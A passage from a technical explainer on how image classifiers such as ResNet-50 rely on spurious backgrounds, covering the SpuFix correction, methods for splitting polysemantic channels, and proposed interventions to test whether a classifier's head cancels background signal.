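The correction worked much better on the network where the researchers had found the components. The other networks had less room for improvement, and the matched directions may also have been inexact. Training first on the larger ImageNet collection helped more than the correction, probably because that collection has separate classes for some of the harmful features, such as bird feeders.

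These results show that the head does not cancel every background. A feeder can add enough to the "hummingbird" logit to decide the answer, and subtracting that contribution makes the mistake less likely. But Neuhaus and colleagues searched for failures and chose test photographs that had already misled at least two of four classifiers, so the scores do not measure how classifiers handle the many backgrounds that cause no trouble.

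SpuFix also removes only the contribution above the class average. Feeders are fully visible in about 15 percent of the hummingbird training pictures and partly visible in another 15 percent, so that average includes some contribution from feeders, which SpuFix leaves in place.

### Channels that mix concepts

Removing whole channels would be a poor way to remove the feeder, because a channel often has more than one role. A ResNet-50 has only 2,048 final channels for 1,000 classes. In 2021, Singla and Feizi looked for misleading features by examining the five most important channels for each class. Neuhaus and colleagues point out that this method missed the feeder, and that some channels were labeled as the object for one class and as a misleading feature for another.

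Researchers call a channel polysemantic if it responds to unrelated things. *PURE* (2024) describes one that responds to both dogs and mazes. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) describes one in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 that responds to both digital clocks and cauliflowers.

Channels that respond to both the object and the background make ablations hard to interpret. Suppose a channel with weight 1 for "deer" has a mean activation of 6, with 2 coming from antlers and 4 from branches. Removing it lowers the "deer" logit by 6, so it appears to be an important deer channel, although two thirds of its contribution comes from the background. Removing single channels can also hide the background's effect. If a background adds 0.1 to the logit through each of 100 channels, removing any one of them changes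 little, but together they add 10.

Hesse and colleagues found mixed channels by comparing their inputs. They first selected channels that mattered to at least two classes. The supplement to *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* defines this as supplying more than 3 percent of the logit in at least 75 percent of a class's training pictures. For each class, they then listed how much every channel in the previous layer contributed to the selected channel's response. If the cosine similarity between two classes' lists was below 0.5, they concluded that the channel detected two different things. For the clocks and cauliflowers, the similarity was 0.47, just below the limit.

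They then split the channel without changing the network's output. One new channel keeps the clock inputs and the shared inputs, and another keeps the cauliflower inputs and the shared inputs. A third keeps only the shared inputs, and the network subtracts it because the first two channels both include them. If the clock inputs add up to 5, the cauliflower inputs to 4 and the shared inputs to 1, the new channels give 6, 5 and 1, and 6 + 5 − 1 equals the original 10.

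Across the mixed channels they found, the first new channel's response to its own class averaged 114 percent of the original channel's response, and its response to the other class averaged −21 percent. The second new channel averaged 125 percent for its own class and −9 percent for the other. The split separated the concepts well, though not perfectly.

This method uses class labels, which limits its value for studying backgrounds. Hesse and colleagues average the inputs over all pictures of a class, so if a channel responds to both deer and forest in deer photographs, the average combines the two.

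*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for labels. It takes the positions where a channel responds most strongly and groups them by which earlier channels caused the response. Each group becomes a new channel, and the new channels add up exactly to the original value. If positions on the deer and in the forest fall into separate groups, a researcher could remove the forest's part of the channel and keep the deer's, which would be a more precise ablation than removing the whole channel.

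### How to test cancellation directly

A direct test would disrupt the proposed cancellation and measure whether the network's answer becomes more sensitive to the background. This requires pairs of pictures that show the same object on different backgrounds. *Inference Dynamics* makes such pairs from Waterbirds by replacing each land scene with a random water scene, and each water scene with a random land scene. For image collections without object outlines, *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) describes a detector that learns to separate object from background with only 287 rough, hand-labelled masks.

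Let h be the list of channel means for a picture, and let v be the difference between the correct class's weights and a competing class's weights. The sensitivity to the background, S, is the size of the net effect N from the earlier comparison of mechanisms.

One intervention removes the background's shared direction from the channel means. The researcher uses some of the pairs to find the direction b, of length 1, in which the means change most when the background changes. For new pairs, the researcher replaces h with

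h − (h·b) · b.

This changes the gap between the two logits by −(h·b) · (v·b). If the head cancels this direction, v·b is zero and the gap stays the same, however strong the background is. S should fall if the head does not cancel it.

The other intervention removes only the channels with negative entries in v. If the head uses these channels to cancel the background, S should rise sharply. In the example with the deer and the branches, S rises from 0 to 8.

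| Mechanism | S at first | After removing the shared direction | After removing the negative channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| The encoder suppresses the background | Small | Small | Small |
| The head ignores the background channels | Small | Small | Small |
| The head cancels the background | Small | Small | Large |
| The background reaches the logit | Large | Smaller | Depends on the channels |

Accuracy would be a misleading measure after the second intervention, because without its negative contributions the correct class scores higher than the competing class in almost every picture, whatever the background.

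A large rise in S does not by itself show that the head has learned anything about the background. Suppose a new background raises all 2,048 channel means equally, and the entries of v have equal sizes and random signs. S is then about 1.8 percent of the total contribution on average, and removing the negative channels raises it to about 50 percent. This is a 28-fold increase in a head that has learned nothing about the background, so the earlier checks with shuffled signs and swapped objects are needed here too.

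The two Waterbirds heads would be a good place to start because they share an encoder but differ greatly in worst-group accuracy. If the new head has a smaller S than the old one but a similar total contribution T from the background, it cancels more of the background. If T has fallen as much as S, the new head mainly gives little weight to the channels that respond to land and water.
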